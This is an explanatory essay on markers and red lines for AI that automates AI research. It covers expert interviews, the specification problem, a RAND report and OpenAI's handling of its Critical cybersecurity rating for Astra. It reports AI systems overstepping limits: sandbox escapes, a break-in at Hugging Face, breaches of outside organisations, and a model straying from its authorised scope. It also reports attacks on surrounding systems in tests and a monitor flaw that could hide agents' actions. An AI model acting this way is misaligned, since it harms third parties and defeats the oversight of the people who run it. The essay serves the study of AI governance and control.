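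Five people wanted an existence proof, meaning one demonstration that AI can do a piece of research on its own, even unreliably. One suggested an AI that trains a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) with careful prompting and very little other help. A doctoral student set a harder test, in which an AI would have to propose a new approach to post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one) and show that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. Anthropic's agents got partway there when they beat human researchers on an AI safety problem, but their result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

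Another proposed marker was a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold, which the company thinks was too high.

One company researcher divided a different kind of milestone, the loss of interpretability, into three stages. First, people would not understand how a model works. Then the model would stop reasoning in steps that people can read. Finally, it would do things that it couldn't explain to us even if it tried, much as nobody can fully explain a language model to a ten-year-old. These stages are mainly markers of danger. The second would matter immediately, because OpenAI monitors its agents partly by reading their reasoning.

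Outsiders may not see some of these markers. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and only four expected a public release. Those who expected companies to keep the models said a company would not want to speed up its competitors and could use scarce computing power more profitably on its own research. Those who expected release thought companies would need the revenue. Two participants would treat a company's decision to keep its best models in-house as a milestone in itself.

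### Companies and universities

Field and colleagues found that company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could remove. Every participant then working at a leading company said colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself. Some academics had hardly thought about it, and one doctoral student said people who raise it risk looking like crackpots.

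Academics and company researchers both have reasons to be biased. Academic reviewers reward criticism, and AI has a long history of broken promises. Companies need to impress investors, and people who believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities to work for them. But a former company researcher gave a better explanation for the difference between the groups: people inside the companies had watched one argument against rapid progress after another turn out to be false. They had also used models that nobody outside had seen. Company researchers could therefore already be familiar with a capability by the time it surprises an academic.

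There were exceptions to this division. One professor saw no obstacle to AI doing a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual. Fifteen participants, including optimists and sceptics, distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder. Both sides can find support in later evidence. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

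### The specification problem

The interviews also covered red lines, limits whose crossing should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Participants were split on whether these are a good idea. The most important objection, which Field and colleagues call the specification problem, was that an exact line stops tracking the danger people fear. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

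The Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from different countries, includes a well-known red line on self-improvement. Field and colleagues quote it in two wordings. In one, no AI system "should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". In the other, no system should *be able to* do so without human approval *and assistance*.

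The wording about what a system does would let a company approve a fully automated research programme once and leave it running for a year. The wording about what a system can do would rule out that programme, but it might also rule out a model that could improve itself but never tries to. Neither wording defines improvement. One participant pointed out that even an ordinary compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, can make an AI system faster.

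Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research under human supervision, which seems to comply with both wordings of the red line. This work also brings the world closer to the acceleration that the red line is meant to prevent.

People can argue about whether AI has met a vague marker, but such a marker can still be more useful than an exact one if they judge it accurately enough. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 10% chance that superintelligence is near. An exact marker is twice as likely to appear if superintelligence is near than if it isn't, so seeing it raises her forecast to about 18%. A vaguer marker is four times as likely to appear if superintelligence is near (80% against 20%), but a panel has to decide whether it has appeared. If the panel is right 90% of the time, a positive verdict raises her forecast to 24%. If the panel is right only 70% of the time, her forecast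 rises to just 15%. The vague marker is more informative only if the panel is right more than about 78% of the time.

This calculation leaves out people's incentives. A company that doesn't want to cross a line can train its model to score just below it if the line is exact, or argue that it hasn't crossed it if the line is vague. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which fairly describes exact lines.

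One participant expected verification to be very difficult. Another said that a threshold would hold back useful work if it were set too early and would be useless if it were set too late. A third thought that AI might cross any threshold set now without much happening, which would make the threshold look silly. Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. They suggested requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research and which models they use internally.

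### Triggers and trip wires

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, which language models mostly drafted under human direction, sets concrete markers without committing anyone to a response. Under its two example triggers, planners who assume long timelines would have to revise their assumptions if AI could complete multiweek software projects or substantially automate over half of AI research.

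But Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as trip wires for an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, and none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically. They give three reasons: thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

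These positions are consistent, because a trigger for rethinking a plan can be less precise than a trigger for halting a training run. The report also matches the type of evidence to the policy. Security measures should respond to what a model can do before its release. Help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, but governments need to build the programmes beforehand. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

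The two examples have the specification problem even as triggers for rethinking. As of August 2026, Anthropic had passed the 50% trigger by a wide margin if "substantially automated" covers work in which Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, but was about halfway to the trigger if Claude has to lead the work.

The software trigger is just as unclear. Greenblatt's agents completed their months of programming, but he reminded them to keep going, so whether they did it on their own depends on how much those reminders matter.

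The report's account of current abilities was also out of date by July 2026, when the break-in at Hugging Face took place. Early that year, the report had described models as having broad knowledge of sensitive fields such as cybersecurity but limited ability to carry out complex operations by themselves.

### How OpenAI judged its threshold

AI companies have gone further than RAND by attaching consequences to some thresholds in their own policies. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the current version, a model that reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

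A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise new strategies for attacking well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal. This second condition is close to a planning threshold limited to hacking.

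OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to receive this rating.

The conditions don't define "many" or "well-protected", so OpenAI had to use its own judgment in confirming that Astra met them. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the answers had leaked into its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While taking that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had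 Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI based its decision on all this evidence together, not on any single score. Its description of what Astra can do matches the condition about finding flaws, and most of the evidence it published also concerns that condition. The rating is therefore stronger evidence of Astra's skill at breaking software than of its ability to plan a whole campaign.

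Acting on "cannot rule out" was a sensible way to deal with the specification problem. OpenAI began tightening its controls 25 days before it was sure, so a dispute about where the threshold was would not have delayed the tighter controls. The drawback is that OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results.

OpenAI's policy did not bar the release of a model that had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the confirmation, as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and it added monitoring that can interrupt a customer's task. According to Axios, OpenAI warned that the monitoring might also stop legitimate work, including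 work unrelated to cybersecurity.

### What set off each response

OpenAI slowed down several times between July and October 2026. The table lists its main responses and what preceded each of them.

| When | What OpenAI did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in |
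| By 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | The break-in, and early evidence about Astra |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules, and extended monitoring | Tests that could not rule out Critical |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned training run | Both |
| 1–3 September | Released Astra with restricted hacking abilities | The Critical rating |
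| 20 September – 1 October | Paused training and internal use of its frontier models | A research model's escape to the internet |
| Late September | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests |

The cause of the two-week pause is the hardest to identify. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) links the pause to a model's escape from its sandbox.

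The timing suggests that the incident mattered more. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote about the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause had ended by then, it must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused after the break-in to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring, the protections that had failed in July.

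The threshold clearly drove some of the other measures. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or evaluations. On 7 August it extended this to all tool use by Astra, and it cites the Critical finding as the reason. This change did not require anyone to be harmed first, so it is a partial exception to RAND's observation that capability milestones don't change policy, though the policy was one company's own.

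Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model comparable in scale to Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, the level below Critical. Astra, the only model rated Critical, took no part. A company that saved its strictest controls for Critical models would have been unprepared for the attack. OpenAI has since in effect lowered the threshold for some of its controls by requiring the new monitoring from Sol's level upwards. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it covers.

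Capability thresholds also don't measure a model's inclination to misbehave. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the test involved in the July incident to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems when they couldn't solve a task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to in 56% of the simulated runs, while Astra, which OpenAI considered more dangerous, never did. But OpenAI had trained Astra to respect such limits and had designed the test with the July incident in mind, so Astra might do worse in a situation that OpenAI hadn't foreseen.

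Its successor did worse on at least one measure. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and that OpenAI dropped plans to release it in October. OpenAI was responding to the model's behaviour in tests, not to a capability threshold or a known attack. This is probably the most encouraging of these cases, because the company acted on a warning before customers had the model. But it seems to have slowed OpenAI only slightly, since ARC Prize listed a score for GPT-6.2 in November.

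The September pause was a reaction to an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had set teams of agents to attack its defences and fixed the weaknesses they found. Some of those agents had escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

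### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

A company can also abandon a threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Under its new policy, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

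That change was a response to competition, not to a capability or an incident. The same prisoner's dilemma discourages any company from slowing down alone. The new condition is consistent with Amodei's proposal in September that companies agree on limits together, but it makes the commitment much harder to rely on, because whether Anthropic pauses now depends partly on how good its rivals' models are, which it can't determine by testing its own model.

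A company without a binding pledge may still pause after an accident, but people outside it can't know in advance what kind of accident would be enough. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The order of events suggests that the breaches were at least part of the reason.

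### What outsiders could see in October

Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed wanted transparency, and outsiders learned more in October. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, following a review it began after the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research also published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

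That weakness matters for every threshold that depends on a model's behaviour, because a company can't respond to actions it doesn't see. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.
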